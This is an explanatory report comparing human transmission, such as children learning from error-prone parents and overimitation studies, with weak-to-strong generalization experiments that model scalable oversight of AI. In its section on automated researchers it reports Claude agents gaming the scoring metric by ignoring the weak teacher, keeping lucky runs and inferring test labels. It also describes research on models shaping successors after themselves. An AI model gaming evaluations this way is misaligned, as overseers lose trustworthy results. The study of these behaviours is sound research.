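# Less capable elders, more capable heirs: human transmission compared with weak-to-strong generalization experiments

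## The two bodies of evidence and how they are compared

Parents and teachers have often taught people who later surpassed them. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have studied a similar situation by training a capable model on answers from a less capable one and checking whether the student ends up better than its teacher. In both settings, the teaching contains mistakes that nobody has marked for the learner.

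Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied Simon, a deaf child who learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents. His parents had taken it up after the age of 15 and made many errors, but at seven Simon signed substantially better than they did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, on answers from a far smaller model at about the level of GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong, yet GPT-4 was more accurate than the smaller model on most tasks.

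In this report, the *elder* is the person who teaches, and the *heir* is the learner who becomes more capable than the elder. Their machine counterparts are known as the *weak supervisor*, which is the less capable model, and the *strong student*, which learns from the supervisor's answers. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student outperforms the supervisor.

### How the experiment works

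Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they give the model an enormous amount of text, and it repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts and some grasp of how people reason and judge, but pretraining does not prepare the model for any particular job. During the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an audience member asked how good the big model had been before further training, and Collin Burns answered that it was "just predicting the next token". The next stage, *fine-tuning*, is much shorter. Developers train the model on examples of the job they want done, each with a label, meaning the answer the model should give.

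The weak-to-strong experiment takes place at the fine-tuning stage. Researchers pick a task with known correct answers, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, and then go through three steps:

1. They make the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels. They then run it on a fresh batch of questions. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
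2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They take another copy of the same large model and fine-tune it on correct labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its teacher makes no mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization on three kinds of task. The first was 22 sets of language questions, converted to two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to write out the best move. The third used the training data for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer. All the models tested came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

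The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code, where raters could not judge whether the code was safe to run or whether the assistant was describing it honestly. They wanted to study this situation before it arrived, but it is hard to study directly, because nobody can score the results of a task beyond human judgment. When a small model takes the human's place, the researchers have the right answers that the supervisor lacks, so they can check what the student did on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

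Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same design. The weak model "stands in for humans", and the strong model represents future systems that people might have to oversee.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

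Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%. The student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that stays at 60% has a PGR of 0, one that reaches 80% has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. Real gaps can be wider. In an example from the talk *Weak to Strong Generalization* (Burns and Izmailov, 2024), the GPT-2-level supervisor got about 62% and GPT-4 about 90% when each was trained on correct labels. A student that closed half of that gap would get about 76%.

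PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student at 79%, with a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, also has a PGR of 0.5, but with a gap that small, a few test questions could change the PGR substantially.

A high PGR also doesn't show where the improvement came from. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for training methods that would raise PGR for a pair of small open models. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, where two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning, although the agents' method brought no significant gain when the team tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer every time and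 ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry, but its score alone would have suggested that the strong model had learned very well from a poor teacher. Human cases carry the same risk, because a pupil who surpasses a teacher may have learned well from that teacher or may have learned from other sources.

The study of Simon includes the same three quantities. Singleton and Newport tested Simon, his parents, and eight children of native signers, whose scores are something like a strong ceiling. A ceiling is harder to find outside language, because nobody can say how a philosopher's pupil would have turned out under a teacher who made no mistakes.

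### Recovering the intent and copying the errors

PGR is a summary measure, and the results it summarizes can reflect two different behaviors. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short account for general readers, frames the question as whether the strong model will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" or imitate its errors. In *intent recovery*, the learner does what the teacher was trying to convey, even where the teaching was wrong. In *error copying*, the learner reproduces the teacher's mistakes along with what the teacher got right.

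To observe either one, look at the cases where the teacher erred. Take the invented figures again, with 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Supervisor right (60 questions) | Supervisor wrong (40 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student gives the supervisor's answer | 52 | 22 | 74 |
| Student is right | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Ceiling model is right | 52 | 28 | 80 |

The student correctly answers 18 of the 40 questions that the supervisor got wrong, which is intent recovery. It repeats the supervisor's mistake on the other 22, but not all of these are copied errors, because any two models that are both wrong will agree when there are only two possible answers. The ceiling model never saw the weak labels and still misses 12 of the same 40 questions, so a fair estimate is that the weak labels account for about ten of the student's 22 errors. A single round of training therefore produced both intent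 recovery and copied errors, and a PGR of 0.5 does not show either one.

Burns and colleagues used a quicker check, which needs only the overall rate of agreement. Here the student and supervisor agree on 74 questions, but the supervisor was right on only 60, so they must share at least 14 mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, even though the students were beating their supervisors.

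It is a little odd that students beat their supervisors at all, because plain fine-tuning on weak labels trains them to copy. It minimizes the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Burns and Izmailov pointed out that with unlimited data and training time, this procedure would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. Intent recovery appears only because real training stops short of that limit and the student starts with abilities it did not get from the supervisor.

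"Intent" is also a looser word for machines than for people. The small model has no intention behind its labels. The experiments measure agreement with the correct answers, which is what the researchers wanted conveyed. A human elder does have intentions, and they can be mistaken. If a father sincerely teaches his daughter a false doctrine and she sees through it, she has recovered his intent only if he cared more about her believing the truth than about the doctrine. These two aims rarely conflict in grammar or arithmetic, but they often do when elders teach values.

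### Matching the parts

A few sources draw the human parallel themselves. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI, explains weak-to-strong generalization using the example of teachers and professors who mentor students who later outdo them. Burns and colleagues compare the generalization they want to "3rd grade-level" supervisors with "12th grade-level" students, and suggest that someone try real third-graders as a source of labels. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024) uses feedback from weaker models to improve stronger ones, and presents this as inspired by how people keep acquiring knowledge without direct instruction. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) connects the training of one network by another to Marvin Minsky's idea that a child's mind passes through a sequence of "teaching selves", each guiding the training of the next. Its student networks also learned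 from the correct labels, though, which removes most of the difficulty.

Matching the two cases part by part goes further than any of these brief comparisons. Each of the four pairs below is an inference that holds only partly.

Elders and weak supervisors both make errors when they teach. A parent is usually far more capable than the child during the teaching, and the child overtakes the parent years later, whereas the strong student is the larger model from the start. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a larger model isn't necessarily better at the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and finishes at 75%. The "weak" teacher starts ahead because it has already practised the task. The paper attributes the student's gain to each model having knowledge the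 other lacks, which is also true of many parents and children.

Both the heir and the strong student end up outperforming their teachers. But a child asks questions, argues and picks other people to learn from, while the strong student in the basic experiment receives a fixed list of labels and cannot query them.

Upbringing and weak labels may be the least similar pair in this comparison. A weak label is one answer to one question, often just a yes or a no. An upbringing includes explanation, example, correction and punishment over many years, and much of it isn't meant as teaching. An elder who gives a wrong answer may also give reasons, and the heir can find the flaw in them, but a student model that gets only a yes or a no has no reasons to examine.

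A student model's pretraining corresponds to an heir's inborn capacities and experience outside the lessons. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to show why pretraining can matter so much. The task depends on two directions in the data, an easy one specific to the task and a hard one useful across many tasks. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining, while the teacher starts from random settings without pretraining. A single step of training on the teacher's labels is enough to move the student toward the easy direction, and the student retains the hard one.

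Human learning seldom follows the order used in the experiments, where a model is pretrained before a weaker one supervises it. Simon saw no ASL except his parents', so whatever he added to it came from the capacities of a child learning a first language. In the comparison, pretraining stands in for both those capacities and everything an older heir learns from books, friends and work. Pretraining text is also mostly written by people. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had probably seen many of the test tasks there in some form, which may have made good results artificially easy to get.

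### People teaching AI, and AI teaching its successor

The comparison has two uses, and the human evidence may bear on them differently. In the use that motivated the experiments, the elders are people and the heir is a model more capable than they are. The experiments substitute a weak model for those people, which may mislead. A GPT-2-level model makes different mistakes from a person, and GPT-4 had little practice during pretraining at predicting the outputs of small models. Future models will have had a great deal of practice at predicting what people say, including their errors, so Burns and colleagues expect that copying the supervisor's errors could be a bigger problem than it was in their tests.

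In the other use, a model teaches its successor. The experiment closely resembles this case, since a model supplies the labels in both. Burns and colleagues tried chains in which each model labels data for a somewhat larger one. OpenAI planned at the time to align a model that could do alignment research and have it work on aligning far more capable systems. By April 2026, Anthropic had written that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors.

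An AI teacher may also have an interest of its own. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could count its successor as another self, because the successor shares its lineage and may inherit its objective and preferences. The model would then have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following the requirements it was given. The paper tests whether each of five models in that position trains the successor as its own continuation, makes it a subordinate or hands it over to the operator. Parents can also be tempted to make their children like themselves, and they share a common makeup with them, so family inheritance looks more like a model training its successor than like people training a model.

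People who accept the comparison can draw opposite lessons from it. Some think capable heirs generally work out what their elders meant, so a strong student with good pretraining should do the same with flawed labels. Others think capable learners are also good at copying, so heirs and strong students alike will take over their teachers' mistakes, especially mistakes that follow a pattern. Sceptics think children and trained models learn so differently that human inheritance is little help in predicting what a model will do with its labels.

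## The case that capable heirs recover what their elders meant

On the optimistic view, a capable learner can already think of many things a teacher might mean, so the lesson only has to show which one is right. A lesson with mistakes can still do that, as long as the right idea fits the teacher's behavior better than the alternatives do. If this is correct, a more capable learner should get more out of a flawed lesson, because it has better ideas to choose from.

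Developmental psychologists have tested part of this argument by studying whether infants treat an adult's behavior as evidence of a goal or simply as something to copy. These experiments can't show an heir surpassing an elder, because the adults are competent and only pretend to fail.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects built in the laboratory, so that no child could have played with them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a box with a buzzer that sounded when someone pushed a recessed button with a stick. The other three were for hanging a loop on a prong, lowering a string of beads into a cylinder and fitting a plastic square over a peg.

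The children were in four groups of ten. One group watched the adult succeed at each act three times. Another group watched him try and fail three times. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high. He showed no disappointment. A third group saw him handle the objects without attempting the act, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

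| What the children saw | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Three successes | 76% |
| Three failures | 80% |
| Handling only | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the act succeed. They didn't succeed by trial and error. After touching the object, they took about five seconds on average to complete the act, compared with four seconds for the children who had seen success, a difference that was not significant.

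These figures can be read as a weak-to-strong result, although Meltzoff does not do so. If the adult's score of zero is the floor and the score of the group that saw success is the ceiling, the PGR is about 1. That overstates how much the children learned from the failures, because the last two groups show that the children would have performed about a fifth of the acts anyway.

The children may have worked out the result from the movements alone, without considering what the adult wanted. Meltzoff tested this with another sixty 18-month-olds. Half watched a woman fail to pull the dumbbell apart, and half watched a mechanical device whose pincers moved and slipped off in the same way. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing the woman and only 10% did so after seeing the device. However, Meltzoff tried the device only with the dumbbell, and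 children might work out where a loop belongs from seeing it repeatedly fall beside a prong, whoever drops it. Results from the handling-only group partly count against this, because the adult there also let the loop fall just below the prong and only two of the ten children hung it up.

The same group provides some evidence against the optimistic view. Nine of its ten children copied the pointless things the adult had done, such as sliding the loop along the edge of a screen. Only two of the other thirty children did anything similar. The children pursued a goal when they could see one and otherwise copied the movements.

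Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Michael Tomasello ran a simpler test in 1998. Infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult perform pairs of actions on objects. The adult said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant them, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidents. The infants then copied almost twice as many of the deliberate actions as the accidental ones. A learner filtering out a teacher's mistakes would do this, but so would an infant who had merely learned that "woops" goes with actions not worth repeating.

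### An odd method with a reason behind it

A learner who knows why a teacher did something strange can tell whether to do it too. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested 27 infants, all about 14 months old, for this ability. An adult switched on a lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Some of the infants saw her do this with her hands free. The others saw her pretend to be cold and use her hands to hold a blanket around herself. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) later repeated the experiment.

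A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. Gergely, Bekkering and Király concluded that the infants were judging whether the method made sense. Someone who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason to, whereas someone holding a blanket has a reason that doesn't apply to an infant whose hands are free. If they were right, infants just over a year old can leave out part of a demonstration because they understand why the adult did it.

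Other researchers have had mixed results with this experiment. Beisert and colleagues, testing 58 infants, first found much the same split, 71% against 29%. But they suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket simply distracted the infants. In another version, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up and played without using her hands. This gave the infants time to get used to the blanket, and longer to see that she couldn't use her hands, before she turned to the lamp. If the infants were reasoning about her constraints, few should have copied the head touch, but 73% did.

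Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the original difference. They tested 63 infants, some in a laboratory and some at home or in day care, and 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. Unlike in the original study, the adult gave no sign of being cold, and so no reason for the blanket, which may have affected the result. Heimann and colleagues also describe a later experiment with 34 infants that did find the difference, 65% against 24%. In additional experiments, the same researchers found a much weaker effect when the adult neither spoke to the infants nor looked at them.

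A third explanation is that infants may find the head touch easier to copy from an adult whose hands are on the table, because infants put their own hands there to steady themselves when they lean forward. The 73% result counts against this, since that adult's hands were under a blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the experiments behind the posture account can also be explained in other ways. Because its explanation is so disputed, the head-touch result is weak evidence for the optimistic view. Meltzoff's experiments with failed attempts support that view better.

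Recognizing someone's goal is also only part of inheriting a skill or value. Tomasello et al. (2005) point out in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that some nonhuman primates understand intentional action better than researchers had believed, yet they don't take part in culture as human children do.

### Better results than the labels

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models given plain fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model in nearly every pairing of sizes. The experiments used 22 language tasks on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of short texts, and guessing would have scored 50% on each. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Even in the most lopsided pairings, the stronger model recovered more than 20% of the gap.

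PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, as expected, since bigger supervisors make fewer mistakes. It also rose with the size of the student, as the optimistic view predicts, because a larger student starts out more capable. The trend with student size did not hold everywhere, and on chess puzzles PGR fell as students grew.

Burns and colleagues also found that, on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers because training rewarded every student for matching the labels, and a larger model has more capacity to match anything, including errors. When a question has two possible answers, a student that rejects the supervisor's wrong answer gives the right one, so the larger students were recovering the intent more often.

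Burns and colleagues themselves raise a less flattering explanation. Large models may find it hard to imitate the mistakes of small ones, at least from the limited data used in fine-tuning. The student would then avoid its teacher's errors because it is bad at copying them, and it might start to copy them if it had more practice at predicting its teacher.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.30 on some measure, and the two models' outputs differ by 0.10 on the same measure. The student's error is then at most 0.20. The proof applies to regression, where the model predicts quantities. For classification, which includes the 22 language tasks, the paper instead gives upper and lower bounds on the student's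 error. It concludes from these bounds that the teacher must be good to begin with and that the student shouldn't train on the labels for too long.

### How the confidence loss works

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward every label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to weaken that pull where the student had a firm view of its own. They added a second term to the training objective, the *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers when they disagree with the weak labels:

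loss = (1 − α) × mismatch(student, weak label) + α × mismatch(student, student's own firm answer)

The mismatch is cross-entropy in both cases. On a yes-or-no task, the student predicts a probability of "yes". To get the firm answer, the method rounds this probability to 1 or 0, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch comes out as "yes". The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. It rises steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

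The formula has the same effect as training the student on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, which pushes the student toward "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student keeps its answer.

Because α starts small, the labels dominate at first, and the student learns the task from them. Once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, even a completely certain label can no longer outweigh the student's firm answer on the same example. After that, the labels still affect training, but mostly by shifting answers the student is unsure about.

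This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Burns and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that GPT-4 trained this way on GPT-2-level labels typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The student also agreed with its supervisor less often, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it was trained on.

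The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, lowered performance on some datasets, and failed on the data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Setting its cut-off requires knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

The jump from 0.25 to 0.8 is good evidence that the student already had most of the right answers available, because a student without them would have become more confident in its own mistakes. But having that knowledge was not enough to make the student use it. Without the extra term, it followed the labels so closely that it recovered only about a quarter of the gap.

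### Drawing out what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues explain their results by *elicitation*. GPT-4 came out of pretraining with many abilities but no indication of which one was wanted. In this account, it can already recognize, say, a correct answer to a science question, so the weak labels only have to indicate that its answers should be correct. Labels that are right 60% of the time may be enough for that, even though they would be a poor way to learn science.

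Three of their other experiments bear on this account. In one, they skipped fine-tuning and put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the seven tasks they tried. Five examples can hardly teach a model commonsense reasoning, so the model must already have had the ability. But the test may make the account look stronger than it is, because pretraining text probably contained questions much like these.

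In another experiment, Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes an answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. They trained the probe on correct labels, so it measured how easily the right answer could be read from those signals. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original student and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, while full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed answers had therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. The student fine-tuned on weak labels scored noticeably below 78% itself, so its own answers didn't use all the information available inside it.

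The last experiment addressed the worry that the students had already seen the answers in pretraining. The students were image models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels, so they can't have been remembering labels from pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the DINO models' internal signals using AlexNet's labels, and it recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap.

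The children in Meltzoff's experiment resemble these students in one important respect, although the comparison is an inference that Burns and colleagues do not draw. Before seeing the adult fail, an 18-month-old already knows that people pull things apart, press buttons and put things into containers. The child uses the failed attempts to work out which of these familiar aims the adult has in mind, then completes the act. In both cases the learner can do something its teacher never demonstrated correctly.

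The children and the student models recover what was meant in different ways. The children saw effort and repeated attempts, and they seem to have been interpreting a person, since they responded very differently when a machine made the same movements. A student model gets no such cues from a list of labels, and it may do well only because the correct pattern is easier for it to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The children needed to see just three attempts, while the student trains on a whole dataset. The children also trusted their own judgment over the adult's slips without being told to, whereas GPT-4 needed the confidence loss to recover most of the widest gap.

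### Claude agents look for better methods

The confidence loss was a first attempt, and by 2026 other methods had recovered far more. In the Anthropic experiment, Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family. The student had about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher had about half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The researchers tuned four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

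Several of the agents' best methods make heavy use of what the student knows before training. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

1. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and records how strongly the student leans each way.
2. It uses these leanings, along with the teacher's own confidence, to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example.
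3. It combines the teacher's label with the student's leaning to make a corrected label. Where the teacher looks unreliable, the corrected label follows the student.
4. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the trained student's predictions to correct the labels again.

The confidence loss gives the student's own predictions the same weight on every example. This method is meant to identify where the teacher made mistakes, which is closer to how a learner separates an adult's accidents from what the adult meant.

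The score of 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by keeping the luckiest of many training runs or by working out correct test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. The researchers applied two methods found on the chat data to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, changing only the methods' settings. The better method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the researchers' own tuning had achieved about half as much. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse.

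Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the student, because the method relied heavily on its untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. The label-correcting method had a similar problem in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where it raised the score by only half a point. The model's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. However, the researchers had asked it only to choose A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have elicited stronger preferences. Using the student's judgment to correct the teacher's mistakes works only where that judgment is sound and researchers can elicit it.

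## The case that capable heirs copy their elders' mistakes

The skills that help a learner work out what a teacher means also help it predict what the teacher will say, mistakes included. On the pessimistic view, capable learners end up predicting the teacher because teaching usually rewards agreement. A learner that could do this perfectly would score best by repeating the teacher's answers, right or wrong. If so, a more capable learner should copy more of the teacher's mistakes, because it can pick up patterns in them that a less capable learner would miss.

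The best-known human evidence is *overimitation*, in which people copy steps that visibly do nothing toward the goal.

### Useless steps that chimpanzees skip

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 three- and four-year-olds at Scottish nurseries. Each watched an adult use a metal rod to get a reward out of a plastic box. The adult first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed the rod into the hole beneath it, where the rod hit a barrier and had no effect. The adult then opened a door at the front, put the rod in and pulled out the reward.

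One version of the box was opaque and the other was clear, so anyone watching the clear one could see the barrier stop the rod. Every participant worked with both versions, and half of them started with the opaque one. Horner and Whiten counted how many of each participant's rod insertions went into the useless top hole. The table gives the median share for each group.

| | With the opaque box | With the clear box |
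|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box kept skipping the step with the opaque one. The children copied it with either box, and their scores did not differ significantly.

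Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because earlier experiments had found that children of this age can tell which changes to a device matter. Horner and Whiten also tried to remove any pressure to copy. Children in a pilot study had said they thought copying was the point of the game. In the main experiment, the experimenter therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and left the room, but they still copied her.

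These results seem to conflict with Meltzoff's, in which 18-month-olds ignored an adult's failed movements and completed the act. The difference may be whether the mistakes looked accidental. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier study in which three-year-olds left out an adult's wrong moves when the adult had said "Oops". In their own demonstrations, nothing marked the useless steps as mistakes, and the children saw them three times before their first turn. Children seem to copy what looks deliberate. If so, they have little protection against an elder's sincere errors, because an elder who believes a step is necessary will perform it deliberately.

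### Copying after training and a warning

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to train children not to copy useless steps. An experimenter showed 63 children aged three to five how to get toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, adding a pointless step each time. With a plastic jar, for example, he tapped the side with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children had to say which actions were necessary and which were "silly", and he praised them warmly when they were right. He then brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent device with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out using both useful and useless steps, told the child to get it out "however you want", and left the room.

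The training did not prevent copying. Lyons and colleagues used three such devices and compared these children with 62 others who had seen no demonstration. Children who saw the demonstration had about 5 times the odds of performing the useless step on one device, 22 times on another and 147 times on the third. Few of the children who had not seen it performed the useless steps, so the devices were easy enough to understand. Children who had done best at spotting silly actions copied as much as the rest.

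Two further tests gave children even less reason to copy. In one, the experimenter told each child the study was over and gave them a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to prepare for the next participant. Copying did not fall significantly on two of the devices. It did fall on the third, but the children still performed the useless step four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration.

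In the other test, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied about as often as the first group, although a test with so few children could have missed a modest drop.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object comes to believe that every action is part of how the object works. On this account, the child has acquired a false belief and isn't copying to humor the adult.

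The children didn't copy every detail, however. On one device the useless step was to turn a basket, which had an awkward handle on top and a better one on the side. Among the overimitators who saw the adult use the awkward handle, 78% found an easier way to perform this useless step. An heir could likewise become more skilled than an elder and still carry on the elder's mistake.

### Social copying and sensible bets

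Many psychologists doubt that false beliefs explain all of this. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe several alternatives. Children may think everyone ought to do the task this way, so leaving out a step would be a mistake, as it would be in a game with rules. Or they may assume every step is somehow relevant, copy all the steps at first and drop the useless ones later.

What an heir inherits depends on why the heir copies. A child who copies a useless step to fit in may know that it does nothing and could abandon it in different company, but one who believes in the step has no reason to abandon it and will probably teach it to others.

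Evidence for the social explanation is mixed. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight. The older ones copied useless actions more after watching a live demonstrator than after a video, as expected if their motive was social. But they also copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, which is harder to explain by a wish to please. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied antisocial demonstrators as much as kind ones, and preferred the kind ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Children may copy anyone when they are unsure how something works, and become selective only when they know there are alternatives.

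Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed most of the social pressure by disguising a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor opened the box using both necessary and useless actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched then copied all the useless actions, although none knew they were in a study.

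Copying may also be sensible. Children grow up among tools whose workings they can't see, and a useless step wastes a few seconds, while leaving out a necessary one can ruin the whole result. Lyons and colleagues themselves regard overimitation as a side effect of a good way to learn. But even if copying whatever looks purposeful works well on average, children who do it will also copy their elders' sincere mistakes.

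Age provides a rough test of the pessimistic view, since older learners are generally more capable. Marsh and colleagues found that overimitation increased between the ages of five and eight. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults reproduce useless actions more faithfully than preschool children. Both results fit the prediction that better learners copy more. But adults also have better memories and more experience of conventions that serve no practical purpose, so their greater ability to learn may not be why they copy more.

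### Inherited theories about a wheel

Elders pass on explanations as well as actions, and these can affect what an heir bothers to try. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on this with students in Lille, France. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Placing the weights close to the hub increased the speed by making the wheel easier to spin, and an off-center arrangement could increase it by giving the wheel a better start.

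The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the last two arrangements the previous student had tried, with their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, where the maximum was about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. When shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which in each pair was faster, students in both the first and last generations got about four and a half right.

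In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory for the next person. Of the 56 who inherited a theory, 15 received one about how close the weights should be to the hub and 17 received one about balance. Only six received a theory that covered both, and the other 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited half of the correct explanation mostly built wheels that fitted that half. They understood it better than students who had inherited no theory, but understood the other half worse.

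The narrow exploration probably caused the lopsided understanding. Some students without a theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too were worse at judging the effects of balance. The inherited theories did not make the wheels slower, because students' gains on one factor roughly offset their losses on the other. Derex and colleagues expect a partial theory to do more harm where many factors matter.

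In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reached a more favorable view of inherited theories. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test of understanding was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also saw speeds dip on many participants' first attempts, and suggest that people were trying their own ideas instead of using what they had inherited.

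Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the Lille study, says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that people with an imperfect understanding of a technology still have some understanding. He points out that the students did not move the weights at random.

The wheel experiments support only part of the pessimistic case. They show that an incomplete theory can keep people from discovering what it leaves out. But the students were no more capable than their predecessors in the chain, so the results don't show whether a much more capable heir would have looked further.

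### Students that get worse as they train

Burns and colleagues saw strong students pick up a supervisor's mistakes during training. On the chat-preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate at first and then less accurate, well before finishing one pass through the data. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

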